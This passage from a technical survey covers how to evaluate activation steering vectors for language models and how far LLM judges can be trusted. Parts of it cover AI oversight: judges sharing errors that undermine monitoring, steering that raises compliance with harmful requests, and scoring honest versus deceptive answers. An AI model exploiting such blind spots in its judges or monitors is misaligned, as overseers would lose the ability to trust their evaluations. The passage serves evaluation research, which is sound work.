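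A placebo has much less effect when the test measures something specific. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, present SteerScope, a set of tests for steering methods. They steered Gemma 2 models toward narrow concepts, and GPT-4o mini rated how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. On 50 concepts, placebo vectors made from randomly split examples raised the rating by 0.001 for the 2B model and 0.034 for the 9B model, while ordinary averaged vectors raised it by 0.314 and 0.457. A random change rarely makes a model mention a particular subject, but many kinds of change could affect how its answers compare with GPT-4 Turbo's.

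### Reversing the sign

A vector that controls a behaviour should increase it in one direction and reduce it in the other. The developer runs the same prompts at strengths $\alpha$, $0$ and $-\alpha$ and measures the behaviour, $f$, each time. Two quantities then separate the effect of the direction from the effect of any disturbance:

$$\text{directional effect} = \frac{f(\alpha) - f(-\alpha)}{2}, \qquad \text{disturbance} = \frac{f(\alpha) + f(-\alpha)}{2} - f(0)$$

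The vectors that Panickssery and colleagues built for Llama 2 13B Chat give one clear case and one doubtful one.

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added | Directional effect | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

The corrigibility vector's effect was mostly directional. For the sycophancy vector, the disturbance was more than twice as large as the directional effect, so the fall in the score is weak evidence about sycophancy. The split between the two is approximate because a score near its maximum can fall further than it can rise, and this asymmetry also gets counted as disturbance.

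Reversing a vector can also explain an unexpected improvement. In SteerScope, some weak vectors raised Gemma 2 2B's score on MMLU, although they were meant only to make the model mention a concept. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or turned into losses. The vectors' directions must therefore have affected the exam answers, since weak pushes in general can't explain the gains.

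The equivalent test for SIMS is to swap the preferred and rejected answers before fitting. If the ranking matters, the swapped version should score below the placebo, and the placebo below the real version. If the swapped version also beat the unsteered model, part of the gain would come from steering itself rather than from the ranking.

A preference score can fall in both steering directions. If readers already like the usual length of a model's answers, they will prefer the originals to both longer and shorter ones. Changing the sign of the steering would reverse the effect on word count, but the win rate against the originals would be below 0.5 for both signs.

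### Increasing the strength

More steering should also produce more of the behaviour, at least until the text breaks down. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested this on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts, using 45 strengths for averaged vectors and 18 for vectors from a trained classifier. GPT-5-nano then sorted about 1.4 million answers into three classes, and human annotators largely agreed with it:

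- too little steering, where the concept doesn't appear;
- successful steering, where a coherent answer to the prompt includes the concept;
- too much steering, where the model no longer answers the prompt coherently.

As the strength increased, the first class shrank steadily and the last grew. Successful answers became more common, then less common. Overall, they made up only 11% to 23% of answers, depending on the model and method, though these figures appear to include strengths that were far too low or too high. The useful range of strengths also differed greatly. On two of the models, the classifier's vectors needed about 20 times the strength of the averaged ones. A developer who compares two methods at the same $\alpha$ could wrongly conclude that one of them does nothing.

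That curve peaks at the steering strength where a model is most likely to express the concept in a coherent answer. Readers could prefer a much lower strength, or zero if they don't want the concept at all.

A positive average shift can also hide many answers that move the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For every question, they measured how far steering shifted the model's leaning toward the target answer. The average shift was positive, but on about a third of the questions the model shifted away from the target. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets. At 50%, the vector moves as many answers away from the target as toward it, so the average can be positive only if the shifts toward the target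 are larger on average. Reporting this share alongside the average exposes the problem.

### Measuring side effects

SteerScope measures eleven side effects. Two are GPT-4o mini's ratings of an answer's fluency and its relevance to the instruction. Five are scores on general knowledge, language tasks, mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following that a program can check. Another two measure social bias. The last two measure how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Many of these tests use external labels, in the form of answer keys or judge models, but none measures which of two answers people prefer.

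To combine them, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its measure and take the average:

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{M_j(0) - M_j(\alpha)}{\text{range}_j}$$

Here $M_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$, with the risk measures reversed so that higher is always better. The researchers tested 23 methods, including prompting and training, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For methods with adjustable strength, $S$ generally grew with the intended effect. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adapts its strength to each token, raised the concept rating by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. The side effects at those settings were 0.11 and 0.12, an average loss of 11% and 12% of each measure's range.

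An average like this can hide a serious failure. If one measure fell by its whole range and the other ten stayed the same, $S$ would be only 0.09. The separate results are therefore more useful for deciding whether to deploy a vector. The table shows some of them for the 9B model on English prompts, at the steering strength that best balanced the concept, relevance and fluency. Each value is a change on a scale from 0 to 2.

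| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Averaged differences | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Spherical Steering, a rotation | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Averaged differences with shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

ReFT-r1 expressed the concept more clearly than a written instruction did, but the relevance of its answers fell by almost half the scale. A test that measured only the intended effect would have ranked it higher. Spherical Steering did no better than the placebo.

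The written instruction is a second useful control because it takes little compute and needs no access to the model's activations. On both models, any activation method that had a stronger effect than the instruction also had a higher $S$. To test whether this result depended on weighting the eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. The result held in more than 99% of them. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

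Side effects also depend on the language of the prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the averaged vectors on the 9B model kept their effect, with a concept gain of 0.54, but their loss of relevance rose from 0.38 to 0.67. A vector that passes in English could therefore fail in other languages. Safety needs a separate test even when the vector isn't meant to affect it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that vectors for traits such as self-awareness made three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests.

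Whether a loss is worth accepting depends on the user's preferences. A reader who wants a playful reply may not mind a small loss of relevance, but someone asking about a medicine probably would. Weighting the scores equally treats a point lost on fluency the same as a point lost on mathematics, and the scores don't show how users would trade one for the other.

### Checking properties with a program

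A program can count words, look for a required heading or test whether a reply is valid code. Its result is the same every time and doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so where such a program exists, it is the most reliable measure of an effect. But it checks only what someone wrote it to check. Fan and colleagues included emoji use among the concepts they tested, and in their example of too much steering, the model answers a question about machine learning with little more than a row of emojis. A program that looked for an emoji would pass this answer, and one that counted them would give it a very high score.

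Surface features such as emojis, capital letters and bold text were also the hardest to steer. With averaged vectors, Fan and colleagues found success rates of 9% to 12% for these features, compared with 20% to 30% for broader behaviours such as asking a clarifying question or speaking as a caring peer. So results on the concepts that a program can verify most easily may be a poor guide to how well a method works on tone or helpfulness.

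### Predicting success from the activations

The internal geometry of a model can give a warning before it writes any steered text. The input is the set of activation differences $d_i$ from which the developer built the vector $v$. If they point in similar directions, $v$ represents them well. If they are scattered, it may match hardly any of them. Braun and colleagues measure this by the average cosine,

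$$\bar c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v, d_i)$$

and found that higher values predicted larger effects and fewer answers moving the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example overlapped less along $v$. A longer analysis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering mainly to inconsistent directions and not to differences in size.

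*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends the result to six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Its best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{variance within the positive examples} + \text{variance within the negative examples}}$$

where each variance is the total over all activations. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, meaning how fast the model's leaning grows with strength. The correlation stayed at 0.74 after the analysis allowed for differences between datasets, and also after it allowed for differences between layers. To find out why, the researchers made artificial activations with a known true direction. The ratio closely tracked how well the averaged vector recovered that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The evidence from real models comes from multiple-choice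 questions, and the study didn't test whether the vectors with a high ratio also kept the text fluent.

Small samples can make the differences look more consistent than they are. If $n$ differences have equal length and are at right angles to one another, $\bar c$ is $1/\sqrt n$ rather than zero, because each difference contributes to the average. That is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250. Shuffling the labels gives a suitable baseline for the developer's own data. Comparing against it would reveal a ranking as random as the SIMS placebo, without generating or judging more answers.

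Both measures have the same sign problem as the CCS loss. Swapping the labels on every pair turns $v$ into $-v$ and each $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which leaves $\bar c$ and the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Neither measure can therefore show that people prefer the positive examples. A biased ranking might even score higher than an accurate one, because the differences could be very consistent if a model always picks the longer answer, whereas what makes an answer good varies from prompt to prompt.

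A steering vector that works may not be the only one that does. Braun and colleagues used seven types of prompt to build vectors from the same examples. The vectors had similar effects, but the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pointed in almost unrelated directions. A working vector therefore doesn't prove that the developer has found the model's one internal representation of a behaviour.

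Geometry also predicts the average outcome better than individual outcomes. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that this limit is unavoidable. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap, and a push toward one concept also affects others. Two vectors can be equally close to the ideal direction for an answer but err toward different concepts, one that helps the target appear and one that suppresses it. According to Gao and colleagues, the activation differences show roughly how large this error is but not whether it will help or suppress the target. They also cite earlier work in which separation between the examples did not consistently predict the outcome.

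Fan and colleagues do better on individual answers by watching the first few steered tokens. Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

1. The steered model writes the first six tokens of its answer.
2. The unsteered model reads the prompt and the same tokens, so that any difference in activations comes from the steering.
3. The program compares the activations at several layers and tokens, for example by how closely the change follows the steering vector.
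4. A classifier predicts too little, successful or too much steering.

With averaged vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 was about 0.80 for concepts in the training data and 0.72 for new ones. Macro-F1 combines the share of a class's cases that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, then averages over the three classes. The classifier recognised too much steering most easily, finding at least 87% of those cases. It mistook 20% to 37% of the successful answers for too little steering. When the predictor ranked the candidate strengths, trying its top 20 was about 98% as successful as trying all of them and used 11% of the tokens.

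Tuning with the classifier takes far fewer resources. But the classifier learned from GPT-5-nano's labels, which record only whether the concept appears in a coherent answer, so it would mark a steering strength as successful even if every reader preferred the unsteered answer.

### What each check supports

Suppose a vector adds a cheerful emoji to each answer. The number of emojis rises with the steering strength and falls when the sign is reversed, a random vector adds none, exam scores and fluency hold steady, and the activation differences are consistent. These results would be the same whether a bank's customers loved the emojis or found them irritating, so the two-worlds argument applies here.

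A failed check can be more conclusive than a passed one, but only about the claim it tests. If steering works as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the ranking did nothing useful, although people might still like the steered answers.

| Check | Result that counts as a pass | Claim it supports | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The real vector clearly beats the placebo | The ranking contributed to the gain | A gain that any fitted vector would produce |
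| Random vector of equal size | The real vector has a larger effect | The direction matters | A general effect of disturbing the model |
| Reversed sign | The behaviour moves the other way | The vector controls the behaviour in both directions | Damage mistaken for control |
| Several strengths | The behaviour changes in order, and few answers move the wrong way | The effect is adjustable and fairly reliable | Too little or too much steering |
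| Fluency and other abilities | Scores stay close to the unsteered model's | The measured side effects are small | Broken text, lost abilities or weaker safety |
| A program that tests a property | The property appears as specified | Steering changed that property | A vector that misses its stated target |
| Consistency of activation differences | Higher than with shuffled labels | The vector is likely to have an effect on average | Examples with no common direction |

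## Using other models as judges and estimating their accuracy from agreement

A judge model, unlike a word count or a reversed vector, can compare a steered answer directly with the unsteered one. If its choices matched people's, a developer could estimate the win rate $W$ from thousands of pairs at little cost. Several research groups have checked whether they match by having people rate some of the same steered text as the judge. Without such ratings, a developer can sometimes estimate several judges' accuracy from how often they agree, but the estimate depends on assumptions that often don't hold for language models.

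### How well judges match people on steered text

Four steering papers report such checks. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo2-32B, the judge in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, with their own ratings of 1,200 outputs. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) used 432 outputs for its check. For *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), 15 people recruited online rated the quality of analogies. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people compared steered with unsteered reasoning in 200 pairs.

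| Study | Question | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* | How well does the text express the concept? | Correlation 0.87 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Is the concept present? | Kappa 0.78 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Is the text fluent? | Kappa 0.62 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Does the text follow the instruction? | Kappa 0.46 |
| *From Geometry to Behavior* | How good is the analogy? | Rank correlation 0.66 |
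| Fang and colleagues | Does the steered reasoning show the strategy more clearly? | Same verdict on 82% of pairs |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so it can differ a lot from the share of identical scores. Macocco and colleagues' judge gave the same score as the human rater on about 84% of outputs for both concept and fluency, but kappa is lower for fluency because fluency scores varied less, which makes chance matches more common.

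Macocco and colleagues also each rated the same 30 additional outputs, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.82. The judge came close to that figure for the concept but fell far short on following instructions. A judge that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other could still do better. Suppose each rating combines a view shared by all raters with an error specific to one rater. If two raters have a correlation of 0.5, a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with a single rater.

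Most of these questions are about whether something is present in the text, which is easier to judge than whether a reader would prefer the answer. Even within one study, agreement fell as the questions got closer to usefulness. Many of the disagreements about following instructions arose when a model was asked to "explain a belief" and defined the word "belief" instead. In all 176 such cases, the judge gave full marks and the human raters gave half marks. If steering made such replies more common, the judge's scores would understate the loss in quality.

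Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, the correlation was 0.81 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B, on which steering had little effect. A judge can easily rank outputs correctly when some plainly contain a concept and others don't. A developer checking whether a mild push toward brevity improved a good chatbot has to compare answers that are much closer in quality.

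The test by Fang and colleagues looks most like a preference comparison, because people and judges saw the steered and unsteered text together. But the judges were told to count how often a reasoning strategy appeared in each, and more backtracking isn't necessarily better. The 82% agreement between judges and people also needs a baseline. According to the judges, the paper's method strengthened the intended strategy in 76% of cases on competition mathematics and 87% on science questions. If people gave similar verdicts on the sampled pairs, a judge that always said the strategy was stronger in the steered text would have agreed with them about as often as the actual judges did.

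Combining several ratings into one score doesn't measure preference either. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) follows *AxBench* in having a judge rate each output from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, then taking the harmonic mean. A clumsy, half-relevant answer that gets 2 for concept and 1 for each of the others scores 1.2. An excellent answer that doesn't mention the concept scores 0, even if every reader would choose it, because the harmonic mean is zero whenever any rating is zero.

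Judges can do much worse when rating the quality of open-ended work. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which didn't involve steering, compared a judge's ratings with the average of three human raters who used the same written standards. The correlation was 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms. The concept-detection results above may therefore be a poor guide to how well a judge would predict preferences between steered answers.

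### Whether the labels could have exposed a bad judge

A high agreement figure is good evidence only if a bad judge would have scored lower. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a measure of this called validation power. It describes a set of labels rather than a judge:

$$\text{validation power} = (\text{people's agreement with the labels}) - (\text{a surface-only predictor's agreement with the labels})$$

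Both terms are corrected for chance. The surface-only predictor is the best of a few simple predictors that use features such as length, punctuation and formatting but can't assess what the text means. If this predictor matches the labels as well as people do, the validation power is zero, and a judge's agreement with those labels is no evidence that the judge responds to anything beyond surface features.

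Chen and colleagues trained such predictors on public sets of comparisons. For each pair of answers, the predictor had to pick the one labelled as preferred, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Set of comparisons | Where the labels come from | Surface-only predictor correct |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes by people | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How researchers built each pair | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How researchers built each pair | 62.4% |
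| RM-Bench | How researchers built each pair, with style varied on purpose | 54.7% |

On balanced pairs, 67.4% accuracy corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.35. If people matched the MT-Bench labels 80% of the time, their chance-corrected agreement would be 0.60 and the validation power would be about 0.25. The 80% is hypothetical, but the comparison shows how much of an apparently good result could come from surface features.

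RewardBench limits the length of its better answers to keep judges from scoring well just by picking the longer one. According to Chen and colleagues, the limit created the opposite bias, and picking the shorter answer is now right on 59.7% of pairs. A judge that simply favors shorter answers would therefore score above chance on the benchmark, and a developer might then use it to evaluate a steering vector that shortens answers.

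Chen and colleagues expected people's votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that follow from how researchers built each pair, but the MT-Bench votes were the easiest to predict. They say their account of what makes labels predictable may be incomplete, or people's preferences in MT-Bench may have depended largely on length, and that they can't separate the two explanations. If the second is right, a judge that relies on length would be partly right about ordinary answers. It would be risky to use on steered answers, because a steering vector can add words without adding the information that usually comes with them, and length may then stop predicting preference.

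Human checks in steering papers may have low validation power too. Macocco and colleagues found that text measures that need little compute correlated highly with their judge's scores. One was the similarity between an output and the concept's name, as computed by a small language model. Another was the share of distinct words in the text, which tracked fluency. Neither measures whether the text is good. The correlations make these measures attractive for detecting a concept or a broken output, but they also mean that agreement between humans and the judge on those questions is weak evidence that the judge could recognise a better answer.

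A judge can be very consistent and still miss when a claim goes beyond its evidence. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the format, order or register, while others overstated the claim, for example by deleting "may" or extending a finding from one river basin to all of them. Three people confirmed which edits changed the claim. Across seven judges, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong or too broad. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56% of these overstated claims, and Llama 4 Scout did so on 9%. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

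Models that judge feedback on computer programs show the same gap between consistency and error detection. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had marked the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time.

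Such a judge could hide most of the damage from a bad steering vector. Suppose steering reduces the share of valid answers from 92.5% to 80%. The judge would approve 94.4% of the original answers and 91.8% of the steered ones. A fall of 12.5 points would look like a fall of 2.6, because

$$\text{reported change} = \text{true change} \times (0.96 + 0.25 - 1)$$

A developer can test without labels whether a judge prefers one of two identical answers. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, ran this test on two Qwen models of 32 and 35 billion parameters. Neither model preferred one copy over the other in any of 102 cases, whether its instructions were neutral or strict. When the answers differed, the judges picked the one that the dataset marked as better in 82% and 87% of cases with neutral instructions, but in only 59% and 79% with strict ones, counting ties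 as misses. Passing the duplicate test doesn't show that a judge can find the better answer, because a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Suppose three judges choose between the same pairs of answers, which no person has labelled. The pairs are balanced, so the answer people prefer comes first in half of them. Judge $i$ picks that answer with probability $a_i$. We also assume that errors are symmetric, meaning $a_i$ is the same whether that answer comes first or second, and independent, meaning one judge's mistake on a pair doesn't change the probability that another judge gets it wrong.

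Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$c_{ij} = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Let $e_i = 2a_i - 1$. This is the judge's edge over guessing, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect judge. Multiplying out gives

$$2c_{ij} - 1 = e_i e_j$$

Three judges provide three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that include judge 1 and dividing by the other leaves

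$$e_1^2 = \frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 68% of a set of unlabeled answer pairs, and each agrees with judge 3 on 62%. The product of edges is then 0.36 for judges 1 and 2, and 0.24 for either of them with judge 3. So $e_1^2 = 0.36 \times 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.36$, which gives $e_1 = 0.6$ and an accuracy of 80% for judge 1. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

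These accuracies would also give the steered answers' win rate, $W$. Unlabelled data couldn't separate a single judge's accuracy from $W$, but with three judges the accuracy seems to be known. If judge 1 is 80% accurate and picks the steered answer 56% of the time, then $W = 0.5 + 0.06/0.6 = 60\%$.

However, the square root has two solutions, because replacing every $e_i$ with $-e_i$ leaves all the products unchanged. Three judges who are wrong as often as these are right would therefore agree at the same rates.

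| | Judges usually right | Judges usually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judges 1, 2 and 3 | 80%, 80%, 70% | 20%, 20%, 30% |
| Agreement between 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 68%, 62%, 62% | 68%, 62%, 62% |
| How often judge 1 picks the steered answer | 56% | 56% |
| Win rate of the steered answers | 60% | 40% |

Each combination of votes is as common in one case as in the other, so looking beyond pairwise agreement doesn't help distinguish them. This is the CCS probe's sign problem, with three judges instead of one. The usual solution is to assume that most judges do better than chance, which is again reasonable for general helpfulness but risky for one group's particular tastes.

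The estimates also need many pairs. With 500 pairs, the 70% figure for judge 3 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The margin grows quickly as the judges' accuracy approaches chance, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

### Judges that err more in one direction

Symmetric errors are a strong assumption for steered text. In an earlier example, people preferred the steered answer 30% of the time, and the judge agreed with them in 80% of those cases and in half of the others. Three such judges with independent errors would each pick the steered answer 59% of the time, and any two would agree on 55.4% of pairs. The formula above would then estimate their accuracy at 66% and the win rate at 77%, although the true win rate is 30%.

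Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, gave a method that can handle such judges. It estimates a separate error rate for each true answer. In this setting it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess about which answer is better in each pair, such as the majority vote.
2. Using those guesses, estimate how often each judge is right when the steered answer is better and when the original is.
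3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that the steered answer is better in each pair, giving more weight to more accurate judges.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the recalculation, each vote multiplies the odds that the steered answer is better by how many times more likely that vote is when the steered answer is better than when the original is. For example, three judges might have symmetric accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70%, with the odds starting even. If the two 80% judges pick the steered answer and the third picks the original, the odds become $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac{3}{7}$, or about 6.9 to 1, which is a probability of 87%.

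Three judges can vote in eight ways. The frequencies of those eight patterns must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, the win rate and two accuracies for each judge. With enough pairs, the method can recover the true win rate of 30% in the example if we assume that judges do better than chance. Without that assumption, the votes also fit a win rate of 70%, with judges who are right half the time when people prefer the steered answer and 20% of the time when people prefer the original. The method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

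Someone who needs only a ranking can assume less. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, show that a single imperfect judge can rank models correctly when it gives each answer one of two scores, such as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the judge accepts a share $t$ of good answers and a share $f$ of bad ones. If the true shares of good answers are $g_s$ for the steered model and $g_0$ for the original, the judge's reported shares differ by

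$$(g_s - g_0)(t - f)$$

As long as $t$ is larger than $f$, the difference has the right sign, even if both values are unknown. This requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same for both models, a condition Vossler and colleagues call strong constancy. They also prove a result for judges that treat their own outputs differently, but it requires at least two judges and four models to rank.

Steering can easily break strong constancy. Suppose 70% of the original answers and 65% of the steered ones are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good answers from either model. It accepts 30% of the bad original answers but 50% of the bad steered ones, because their confident tone hides the faults. Overall, it accepts 72% of the original answers and 76% of the steered ones, even though the steered model is worse.

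With three or more possible scores, the ranking can be wrong even if the judge treats both models alike. This matters because *AxBench* and many later steering papers use a scale from 0 to 2. The table below gives an invented example in which the judge's scores fit two different explanations.

| | Share scoring 0, 1 and 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, original answers | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.80 |
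| Judge's scores, steered answers | 50%, 15%, 35% | 0.85 |
| True scores if the judge is always right, original | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.80 |
| True scores if the judge is always right, steered | 50%, 15%, 35% | 0.85 |
| True scores if the judge gives 0 to a quarter of the answers that deserve 1, original | 10%, 80%, 10% | 1.00 |
| True scores if the judge gives 0 to a quarter of the answers that deserve 1, steered | 45%, 20%, 35% | 0.90 |

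The same scores can be consistent with the steered model being better, if the judge is perfect, or worse, if the judge is slightly harsh toward average answers. Vossler and colleagues prove that this can happen with any number of judges. They propose varying the assumptions about the judges to see whether the ranking changes. On five datasets, some rankings held up well, including those for hard science questions and summaries, but those for competition mathematics problems did not.

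### When judges share a mistake

A vote of several judges can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks. Fang and colleagues used a vote of three models for this reason, and tested whether the result depended on GPT-4o, which had also helped select the steering directions. When they removed GPT-4o and required the other two to agree, their method's success rate fell only from 76% to 72% on mathematics and from 87% to 82% on science. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, but the test would not reveal a bias that all three models share.

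A shared bias can badly distort an estimate of accuracy. Suppose three judges are each right on 70% of pairs. Any two of them would agree on 58% of pairs if their errors were independent, but a shared bias raises their agreement to 84%. The formula for three judges then gives $e^2 = 0.68$, so $e$ is about 0.82 and the estimated accuracy is about 91%.

A shared preference for longer answers could produce exactly these numbers. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in about 74% of pairs, and each judge picks it in about 91% of pairs, with errors independent of the other judges'. Each judge then matches people's preferences on 70% of pairs, and two judges agree on 84%. The 91% accuracy estimated from their agreement is really the rate at which they pick the longer answer, because agreement measures how consistently judges apply a shared criterion, whether or not people share it too.

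More judges don't solve this problem. A majority of three independent judges with 70% accuracy would be right on about 78% of pairs. With the three judges that favor longer answers, the majority is right on 73%, and adding more judges like them could never raise that above 74%. A fourth judge allows a statistical check, because there are then more vote patterns than unknowns. The check can reveal, for example, that two models from the same company agree more often than their accuracies would predict. But it can't reveal a bias that all the judges share to the same degree, because the statistical model fits equally well whether the judges are independently picking out the longer answer or the better one, with some errors.

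Measurements of real models suggest that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, as did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. The most capable judges from different companies may therefore be less independent than a developer expects.

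Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve. Their measure compares the agreement between two models with what their accuracies alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

For the judges in the example, this is $(0.84 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58)$, or about 0.62, where independent judges would score 0. Calculating the expected agreement requires the judges' true accuracies, which in turn require an answer key. Without one, a high rate of agreement could mean that the judges are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. As with a judge's preference for its own outputs, much of this effect should cancel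 when both answers come from the same model.

Both studies mainly used questions with known answers and models from before the middle of 2025, so they don't measure shared errors about preferences between steered answers. But other results also suggest that judges share errors. In the study by Chen and colleagues, all seven judges, each from a different company, noticed more of the edits that broadened a claim than of those that made it more certain. And if the 14 judges of programming feedback had each caught a quarter of the invalid items independently, at least half of them would have rejected any given invalid item only about 4% of the time, but a majority vote caught 19% of these items. The judges differed in skill, which explains part of the gap, but they probably also caught the same obvious faults and missed the same subtle ones.

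Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges rejected it, which caught 31% of the invalid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Scoring judges by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction is another way to evaluate judges without an answer key. It scores a judge's report by how much it helps predict what other judges will say about the same item. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* to reward people for honest reviews when nobody can verify them. If the other reviewers are honest and the scoring uses the right probabilities, a reviewer gets the highest expected score by being honest too.

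Rewarding agreement alone would be too easy to exploit, because all the judges could always pick the first answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this by subtracting the agreement that occurs between reports on different items:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree on the same pair}) - P(\text{agree on two different pairs})$$

Two judges who always pick the first answer agree every time, whether their votes are on the same pair or different pairs, so their score is zero. With balanced pairs and independent, symmetric errors, votes on different pairs match half the time, and the score is $c_{ij} - 0.5 = e_i e_j/2$. A judge that flips a coin therefore gets zero. The judges with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 70% would get average scores of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.12, which ranks them correctly.

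The same weakness remains when judges share a bias. Two of the judges from the example that favor length would score $0.84 - 0.5 = 0.34$ with each other. A third judge that picks the answer people prefer 90% of the time, and makes its errors independently, would agree with each of them on 66% of pairs and score 0.16. The most accurate judge gets the lowest score because the others' votes depend mostly on length, which its own votes don't predict very well.

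Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models with up to 405 billion parameters. A smaller model measures how much one model's answer helps to predict another's. Qiu et al. report that the method favours honest, informative answers over deceptive ones even when the evaluated model is much larger than the one scoring it. Internal Coherence Maximization, described earlier, similarly looks for labels that a single model can predict from one another.

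Separately trained models have more reason to agree on facts than on preferences. They may agree about a steered answer because they have all learned what readers like, or because they all favour confident, well-formatted text. Peer prediction can separate these explanations only if some judges don't favour such text, and even then its scores favour the larger group. Its guarantee of honesty also has limited meaning for a judge that isn't trying to earn a score. The guarantee covers only whether a report reflects what the judge perceived, and a judge can honestly report a biased impression.

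### What disagreement can rule out

Disagreement between judges limits their average accuracy, without any assumption about independence or symmetry. When two judges pick different answers from a pair, exactly one of them has picked the answer people prefer. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, then

$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} \le 1 - \frac{d}{2}$$

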